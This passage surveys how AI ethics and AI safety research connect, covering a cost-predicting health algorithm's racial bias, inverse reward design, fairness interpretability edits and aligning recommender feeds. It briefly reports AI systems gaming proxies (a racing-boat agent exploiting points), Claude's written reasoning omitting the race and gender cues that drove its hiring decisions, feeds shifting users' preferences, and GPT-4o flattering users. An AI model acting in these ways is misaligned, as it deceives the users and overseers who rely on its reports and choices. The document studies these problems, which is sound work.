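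Lazar also helped organise a workshop at Stanford on broadening AI safety. Stanford Ethics in Society reports that participants noticed safety researchers rarely involve community advocacy groups, although these groups may know a lot about how a system affects people. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said that outsiders could not tell where the public should have a say until they saw more of how companies develop a model. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* later built on Lazar and Nelson's article and proposed research topics for people from both fields.

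### Inside and outside the companies

Political philosophers gave alignment researchers a reason to ask who had agreed to a system's rules, as well as whether the system followed them. They also drew on fairness research for cases in which software had already gone wrong, which made alignment a problem about existing institutions as well as future machines. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which Gabriel led, lists biased systems in policing, health care and mortgage lending as real examples of misaligned values.

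Gabriel's job gave him close contact with both fields. In his 2020 paper he thanks DeepMind's safety researchers, including Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, the ethics researchers Laura Weidinger and William Isaac, and also Nick Bostrom and Lazar. For the veil experiments, he and his colleagues had custom-built software that could run a real-time game for hundreds of participants. But his employer didn't have to adopt his conclusions. The research team wrote the rules for Sparrow, the chatbot he helped to build, without a public vote or a choice behind the veil.

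Kasirzadeh moved from Toronto and the Australian National University to Edinburgh and then to Carnegie Mellon. She stayed in universities but worked with company researchers on the paper about Nora and on DeepMind's list of harms from language models. This let her contribute to the companies' research and still publish a story in which a technology giant's ethicists help it look good. Since 2025, she and Bálint Gyevnár have also surveyed papers to measure how far apart the two fields are.

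Lazar had the most freedom to criticise the companies but the least access to their systems. He and Nelson told governments in *Science* that the companies' favoured research agenda was inadequate, but others had to test a sociotechnical approach on an actual model.

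## Computer scientists who treated bias and misalignment as one problem

Several computer scientists started from a practical problem that AI ethics and AI safety share. A designer has to give a system a measurable target, and the system may hit that target and still do harm.

Some biased systems fail at their own task. The products in *Gender Shades* misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often, so better accuracy for those women would have made the products fairer. More accuracy doesn't help when the target itself is wrong. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) treat a wrong target as a separate source of racial bias that is harder to detect.

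### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Their examples came from health care. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to score patients by risk. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

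They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, although the software did not use race as an input.

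The bias arose because the manufacturer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that mistrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce the care Black patients receive.

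A fairness test called calibration shows exactly what went wrong. A score is calibrated across race if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here *R* is the risk score, *Y* is an outcome and E means the average. Black and white patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. The software roughly met this standard when the outcome was cost, but failed it when the outcome was illness. An auditor who checked the software only against its own target, cost, would have found little wrong.

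The researchers then trained three new versions on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted, and compared the 3% of patients that each one scored highest.

| What the software predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
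| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This version was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

In the paper's larger and best-known estimate, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This measures the whole gap, but it relies on health records from after the software had made its predictions. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the target.

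Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined cost with health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and in 2019 they still only hoped to include the change in a future product.

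### The same case as a misspecified reward

In AI safety terms, the hospital's true objective was to help the patients who would benefit most, and next year's cost was the proxy. OpenAI's racing boat had the same problem, with points as the proxy for finishing the course. Each proxy seemed sensible because it usually rose with what people wanted. Both systems scored well on their proxies, so a more powerful learning method would not have fixed either problem.

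The harm arose in different ways, though. The boat agent tried actions until it found one way of scoring that its designers had not expected. The health software only made predictions. Its proxy was wrong from the start because Black Americans receive less care, and anyone who compared spending with illness by race could have seen this. Knowledge of the health system was essential here, and techniques for stopping an agent from exploiting loopholes would have helped little.

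The analogy also assumes that somebody made a mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable target, since the programme was partly meant to save money. If saving money was the hospital's real aim, the software was well aligned with the hospital, and the conflict was between the hospital and its patients. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, allow for such conflicts by giving the policymaker and the algorithm's designer separate objectives. Better specification brings a system closer to what its designer wants, so if the designer wants the wrong thing, someone else needs the power to object. A better target also would not have given Black patients the care they had already missed.

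### Robots that doubt their own reward

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded, has worked mainly on cases where the designer makes a mistake. Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this to the reward function, the formula that tells an agent how many points each outcome is worth. Russell was a co-author. They argue that an agent should treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. Their example is an engineer called Alice, whose robot meets lava that she never planned for. With invented numbers, it works like this:

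1. Alice trains the robot on a map of dirt and grass. It gets 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. She doesn't think of lava, so lava scores 0.
2. The robot considers other rewards that Alice might have meant, and asks how well her formula would have served each one on the training map. If she had really wanted it to cross grass, her formula would have served her badly, so that is unlikely. But lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 without changing anything on a map that has none, so the robot treats the three values as equally likely.
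3. On a new map, a detour crosses six squares of dirt and is worth 10 − 6 = 4. The direct route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, so it is worth −2, 8 or 18.
4. The robot compares the worst cases, −2 and 4, and takes the detour.

A robot that took Alice's formula literally would compare 8 with 4 and drive into the lava. A robot that averaged the three possibilities would do the same, because their average is also 8, so uncertainty about the reward protects a robot only if the robot is also cautious.

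In symbols, the method assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

*V* is the true reward the robot would earn on the training map by following the written reward, and β is the robot's estimate of the designer's skill at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true rewards from the written one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grids, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. It substantially outperformed a robot that took its reward function literally, even when both relied on raw measurements and had no lava sensor. It did less well when software had first sorted every square into one of the familiar types of terrain. The cautious robot will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, improved on the method by having the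 robot ask its designer to choose between possible rewards. *AssistanceZero* (2025) continues the Berkeley work with "assistance games", in which a machine has to work out a person's goal while helping them.

Inverse reward design would probably not have caught the health algorithm's bias. The method treats the written reward as reliable in the training environment but uncertain in new ones. The manufacturer's training data already contained the gap in care, so a machine using this method would have treated ranking patients by cost as what its designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of the designer's errors leaves out systematic bias, and they had not yet tested it on human designers.

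### "Concrete Problems" against real accidents

Inioluwa Deborah Raji had studied audits of facial recognition with Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who wrote *Gender Shades*. Roel Dobbe had a Berkeley doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science. Around 2020, at New York University's AI Now Institute, Raji and Dobbe checked the founding agenda of AI safety against systems that had failed in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines real cases of three of the agenda's five problems.

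For safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars, whose makers collect data by testing them on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how their drivers behaved but rarely did, and American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a lorry in Florida after failing to distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but he relied on it and did not react. Both cars had the kind of human override that safety researchers recommend, but it failed because of how people used it.

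Raji and Dobbe's example of a harmful side effect was the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released subscribers' records for the contest, and after a group of subscribers sued over their privacy, it cancelled a planned second contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have done so without America's unusually strong protection for video records. They point out that a reward can benefit the company that sets it and be "inherently harmful to another population". The usual account of side effects, in which a well-meaning designer overlooks something, doesn't cover such cases.

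Scalable oversight concerns goals that take too many resources to check often. Their example was IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patients' records, so it learned from treatment guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers, the evidence included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's advice. The centre ended the project before doctors trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

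Raji and Dobbe ask safety researchers to do three things:

- study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as flaws in theory
- derive their list of problems from real cases
- give people affected by a system a say in what counts as safe, including ways to object

The crashes support the first two requests well. Investigators found causes in management and habit that no reward function would contain. But Raji and Dobbe picked their few cases to illustrate problems, so the cases can't show which kinds of failure are most common. Raji and Dobbe also left out reward hacking, which has since become one of the better-documented problems on the original list. The existing vocabulary describes Watson quite well, since the trouble began with a poor proxy.

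### Preferences that don't exist yet

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) more directly challenged Russell's principles, which were the central idea of his research centre. Thomas Krendl Gilbert worked at the centre, which partly funded him.

The argument depends on a distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy. Alice's robot is uncertain because it doesn't yet know her view about lava, which it can find out. A question is indeterminate if the people concerned have no agreed standard for answering it, so the machine has no answer to discover. Dobbe and colleagues compare this to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. They say value alignment assumes that an exact answer exists and that enough data will reveal it. They think people have to settle indeterminate questions by deliberation, and that building the system can change what people want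 from it. They also object that learning preferences from behaviour may require close surveillance.

They also criticise AI ethics. In their view, fairness researchers look for equal outcomes between groups but leave designers or the public to settle the disputed meaning of "fair". Critics who completely reject a technology, such as facial recognition, provide a useful check but may offer no alternative.

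Dobbe and colleagues describe four dilemmas that developers cannot resolve with a formula. The health algorithm is not one of their examples, but it makes the dilemmas easier to understand.

| Dilemma | What it would mean for the health algorithm |
|---|---|
| Include more people, or reach a decision | Do patients help choose the target, and who decides if they disagree with the hospital? |
| Leave something out of the model, or represent it badly | Should the software ignore barriers to care, or reduce them to a crude number? |
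| Meet the specification, or work well in practice | Is it enough to predict cost accurately? |
| Let people leave, or let them object | Can patients refuse to be scored, or challenge the target? |

They want developers to set up channels for dissent at every stage, and to be willing to abandon a system if serious objections remain. This would have helped with the health algorithm only if patients had known about it, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that many people don't realise such software is in use.

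Under Russell's approach, a machine uncertain about human preferences can also learn that people disagree, but it still needs a rule for whose preferences count, and more observation won't supply one. *Hard Choices* offers no such rule either, which is its weakness. The paper calls its framework preliminary and does not try it on a working system.

Dobbe now teaches at Delft University of Technology. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report. According to his biography in the paper, his research informed environmental assessments in the EU's AI Act and the Dutch algorithm watchdog.

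### One book for both histories

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a history of both fields, told as a single story for general readers. It begins with biased word associations, fairness measures and opaque models, then moves on to reinforcement learning and machines that infer what people want. In a Literary Hub interview that year, *How Can Machines Learn Human Values?*, Christian called discrimination one of the main themes in both the ethical and the safety issues, and traced it to the way engineers train these systems.

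The book's publicity includes praise from Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of unfair algorithms, and from James Barrat, who wrote a book warning that AI could end humanity. Publishers choose such quotations, but few books could have drawn praise from both. Safety readers did not always discuss both bias and misalignment. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a long interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the section titles follow the later chapters, from "Shaping" to "Uncertainty", and none is about fairness. *Book Review: "The Alignment Problem" by Brian Christian*, on an online forum, covers fairness, but as a trade-off with accuracy. The health study shows that this is too simple, because accuracy depends on what a system is supposed to predict.

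Christian has since done technical research himself and has ties to Russell's centre and an Oxford laboratory, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brian Christian*. He co-wrote *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which examined the reward models that stand in for human raters. The researchers had ten of these models score single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing. Eight scored "love" highest, one "life" and one "freedom".

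### Safety tools for finding bias

Fairness research now covers reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups and can reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting alone does not correct this. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model's training and proves that the fairness carries over to the chatbot trained with it. The proof does not show which definition of fairness to use, and judgements about bias vary between populations, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out.

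Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is now also used to find and reduce discrimination. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models treat job applicants equally. Samuel Marks works at Anthropic, whose researchers had earlier found that a written warning against discrimination made Claude much less biased. Karvonen and Marks included such a warning in every test, using real CVs with names changed to suggest a different race or gender.

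In a simple test, the warnings worked. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6–9%. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference.

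The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its explanations never mentioned either. This result also matters to safety researchers, who hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal activity. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these for prompts about Black and about white people, and took the difference as a "direction" for race. They adjusted each activation *v* as follows:

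v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *u* is the direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black applicants averaged 3 along the direction and white applicants 1, the edit would set every applicant's value to 2. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented prompts. Mistral Small's score on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 percentage points, but the smaller Gemma-3 model's score fell by 3.7. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) cites the study and uses a related tool to look for racial bias in medical uses of language models.

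An employer can use this method only on a model whose internals it can change, and the researchers tried the edit only on open models. They tested only two racial groups and two genders, and usually left out a detailed job description. An edit for race and gender would not help an applicant whom a model marks down for age or disability.

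## Aligning recommender systems with users' values

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees. Safety researchers had few powerful optimisers to study outside games and simulations, and recommender systems were one that billions of people already used. Ethics researchers could study the harm these systems were already doing. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that software that promotes job openings can discriminate, and that a music service decides which artists get an audience. Most feeds also optimise a proxy, engagement, which covers clicks, replies and viewing time.

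Much of the work came from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or used its money.

### How one weight can reorder a feed

To rank posts for a user, a model first predicts how likely that person is to take each of several actions on a post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(retweet) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

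Twitter published part of its code in 2023. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted for half as much as a retweet and a reply for 27 times as much, which gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 27 for a reply. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(retweet) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 27 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
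|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 5% | 2% | 4% | 1.13 | 0.09 |

With Twitter's weights, the insult ranks above the photograph. The photograph moves ahead if engineers cut the reply weight below about 4.2, for example to 1, and change nothing else.

People reply to posts they like and to posts that anger them, and the ranking formula counts both kinds of reply the same. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research which found that the feed on X, formerly Twitter, favours posts that clash with users' own values. The researchers suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and then get more of them. Negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", can counteract this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's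 *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the 2023 formula gave such signals a high weight, and that platforms change their weights often. X still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted actions, according to its description of its code.

### From clickbait to a list of values

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) treated the feed as an alignment problem. Jonathan Stray and Steven Adler were then at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had led the work on inverse reward design, was at Berkeley. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon listed no affiliation, and their employer had kept their names off earlier versions of the paper.

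They examined what platforms had already done to improve their feeds and found that engineers followed the same routine each time. For example, when staff noticed that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading headlines, they paid people to label examples of clickbait, trained a classifier on the labels and ranked whatever it flagged lower. Platforms handled other values similarly. Spotify defined a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for well-being, but by 2021 it had published nothing on whether well-being improved.

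Stray and his co-authors thought this routine worked but was too slow and narrow. Engineers fix one problem at a time, usually after it has spread, and may cause another. A platform that switches from maximising clicks to maximising time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Staff also tend to notice the problems that affect them and their friends, so their moral views end up in the system.

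The paper proposed standard measures of well-being and feeds that learn a user's values through interaction, with inverse reward design as one possible method. It also proposed asking people for considered judgements, for example by showing them a summary of a month's viewing and asking how happy they were with it. Finally, it proposed that users help design the system. An online service that matched donated food with volunteer drivers had already tried this. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how the service should work. Participants considered the result fairer.

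Stray had joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI by 2022, when "Building Human Values into Recommender Systems" appeared with 21 authors. They included staff from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, legal scholars from Amsterdam and members of a Stanford psychiatry laboratory. Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT, was again a co-author. The group's expertise covered recommender systems, AI alignment, journalism, political science, psychology and law.

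The group treated "alignment", "fairness" and "well-being" as different names for concerns about values, and compiled a list of values that a recommender might serve. They started with AI ethics policy documents, BBC research on its users and technical standards for well-being, then added the feminist ethic of care and African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds between people. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI rated and discussed the list. Stray and colleagues preferred to talk about values because a list of harms is not enough to build a feed. A rule against false news, for instance, does not determine which true stories to show.

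### One button as an anchor

Smitha Milli co-wrote the inverse reward design paper at Berkeley, then worked on a similar problem as an intern at Twitter. She worked with Luca Belli of Twitter and Moritz Hardt, a paid consultant to the company who had co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop. They presented the result at FAccT, and thanked the safety researcher Tom Everitt for comments on a draft.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, wanted to replace hand-picked weights with an estimate of the probability that a user values a tweet, given everything the user did with it:

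P(V = 1 | all observed actions)

*V* is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe *V* directly, so the method needs one action whose meaning is clear, called an anchor. Milli and her co-authors used Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that anyone who pressed it did not value the tweet. They then drew a diagram of how the actions depend on one another. For example, a user has to open a notification before replying to the tweet. The anchor, the diagram and three days of notification data let them estimate, with a statistical model, how strongly each other action indicated value.

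The first full diagram gave absurd results, with most actions counting as evidence that the user did not value the tweet. This happened because the diagram did not account for people often opening a notification to find out what it is before they press "See less often". After the researchers added this link to the diagram, a click implied a 65% chance that the user valued the tweet, watching a video 77% and replying 93%.

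The method makes the designer's choices explicit, but it still requires many of them. Milli and her co-authors judged the diagram partly by whether its results matched their expectations. They also assumed that randomly chosen notifications had no value to anyone. The 93% estimate for replies is hard to reconcile with their remark that people sometimes reply because they are angry. They suggested comparing the estimates with what users say in surveys, but had not yet done so.

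### Surveys and predicted answers

Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks whether they were satisfied with recommended videos. Surveys reach only a tiny share of users, so platforms train a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond, and can then rank posts by the predicted answer. This model closely resembles the reward model in training from human feedback, and both only approximate people's judgments. Stray and colleagues call the approach a promising way to align recommenders but warn that the predictions are proxies, which platforms must keep checking against real answers.

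Behavioural signals can also be unfair to some groups. If older people read more slowly, a platform that treats reading time as satisfaction will overestimate how much they like what they see.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, mostly from seven large platforms and from universities. Participants thought that signals other than engagement had much unrealised potential. The obstacles were practical and included too little data, poor data and complicated trade-offs.

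### A penalty for changing the user

A feed can also raise engagement by changing what people want. In 2022 most recommenders were designed to predict a user's immediate response, but companies were increasingly using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks or months. A system trained this way has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards those that are easiest to satisfy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote an earlier paper on this incentive.

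Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict such shifts before launch and train against them. Russell and Hadfield-Menell were co-authors. The method first uses records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. It then compares the result with a "safe" path, such as how preferences would develop if the feed were random, and calculates the distance between them:

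D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here *xₜ* is the item the user picks at time *t*, *uₜ* is the user's preferences under the recommender, and *uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ* is the preferences the user would have had on the safe path. Each product is the item's value to someone with those preferences. Suppose a feed has drawn a cookery enthusiast into political quarrels, and the quarrel she picks today is worth 8 to her. If it would have been worth only 3 to her with her safe-path preferences, it adds 5 to the distance.

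Carroll and his co-authors took the idea from safety research on side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. In their simulation, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse on the metric than one that considered only the next click, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

All the users were simulated, and nobody had yet measured how often real feeds cause harmful shifts. The safe path is also debatable, because someone who comes to love opera through good recommendations has left that path just as the cookery enthusiast has. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will penalise some harmless systems.

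### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli next tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, she and her co-authors recruited 806 Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and also obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from. The Center for Human-Compatible AI paid for the study.

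In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm with a chronological list. They measured the differences in standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the opposing political side (0.24), and made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (0.06), but liked its political tweets less (0.18).

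The researchers then reranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This list was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, so users' wishes worked better when combined with a social goal the researchers had chosen.

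The study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, covers a single moment and a very small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

### Reranking without the platform's help

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed people's feeds and measured the effect on their attitudes. *Science* published the study in 2025. In the summer before the 2024 election, 1,256 American X users completed the ten-day experiment. After a three-day baseline, a browser extension sent each feed to a server, where a language model looked for posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices. The server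 moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this with about three years of change in American attitudes. The margins of error are wide, though, with the first group's ranging from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Neither change to the feed significantly affected the time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts.

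The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray led, tested several rankers for much longer. In January 2024 the Center for Human-Compatible AI invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms for $60,000 in prizes (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2024). The experiment tested three of the entries and two rankers that the organisers chose. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report results for 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025.

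| Ranker | What it did | Effect on hostility between parties, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Showed posts that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
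| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the result of Piccardi and colleagues, but that earlier experiment measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party.

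The effect is small, and the experiment had ten main outcomes. If the rankers had changed nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test. The result is more convincing because all five rankers moved hostility in the same direction. The rankers had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people shown extra news.

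Engagement held up better than many critics of social media would expect. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. A platform could therefore adopt some of these changes with little or no loss of engagement. But users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

Diverse Approval, which Milli helped build, was the most direct test of bridging, or ranking posts by approval across divided groups. The scoring in Anthropic's public constitution was similar, in that a statement needed support from both groups of voters. Diverse Approval relied on a language model's predictions of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would think of a post. It had no significant effect on hostility and reduced the time people spent on X. Other evidence on bridging is also mixed. *Re-Ranking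 News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) notes that X and Polis have used it "with varying success". In an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives only in some cases.

### Who can run the experiment

Researchers used browser extensions because these don't require a platform's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method by Piccardi's team, warns that experiments on social media are becoming harder to run. Extensions don't work on phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. The experiments are also expensive. The Center for Human-Compatible AI put the cost of testing one ranker at about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed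 the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension, 3,739 answered the final survey. In a lecture titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Budak, who co-authored the study, describes the heavy engineering work and the difficulty of coordinating so many institutions.

Researchers who work with a platform get much more data but depend on the company. Milli had data on millions of users while she was an intern at Twitter, compared with 806 when she studied it from outside. Academics who ran experiments with Meta during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation from showing users a chronological feed or fewer posts by like-minded sources. Later results differed, possibly because the changes tested with Meta did not target hostile content directly. X's published code only partly substitutes for access, since the 2023 version lacked the data and many of the model's details.

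More open platforms make outside research easier. Bluesky, for example, is a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Around the 2024 election, *Detox for Social Media*, a study from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to three custom algorithms.

Even a perfect extension would miss part of the effect, because it changes what a few people read but not what everyone else writes. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility more than their experiment did, because politicians and journalists would adapt to it. This is plausible, but only a platform can test it.

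### Whose values a feed should serve

Even with better access, someone would still have to decide what a feed should aim for. "Building Human Values into Recommender Systems" describes someone with an eating disorder who asks for diet videos. Showing the videos may harm the user, but to refuse, the platform has to infer an illness and override a stated wish. Free expression can similarly conflict with other people's safety.

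One response is to let users decide how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that lets people rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But Milli's audit suggests that many people would choose a feed that is gentle to their own side and still harsh to the other, and a society might reasonably want less of that.

The challenge had the opposite difficulty, because a platform that adopted the rankers would be trying to change the political feelings of people who had not asked for it. The organisers had chosen lower hostility as a goal, and participants had agreed to take part in research. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that changing users' feelings this way raises serious ethical questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Some activists would still object that anger at an opponent can be justified, which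 a ranker that lowers "moral outrage" does not take into account.

### From feeds to chatbots

The problem also applies to chatbots, because a company can train one to win its users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like clicks, these ratings are a proxy for what users value. A company that trained a chatbot to keep people subscribed for months would also create the incentive that Carroll and his co-authors described, since people who have become dependent are easier to please.

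The remedies for recommender systems apply less well to chatbots. Surveys can still be used, since a company can ask someone a month later whether a chatbot's advice was good. Bridging works on public posts that many people see, whereas only one person sees a private conversation with a chatbot. Carroll's penalty compares a feed with a random selection of posts, and it has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, which writes its own replies instead of selecting posts.

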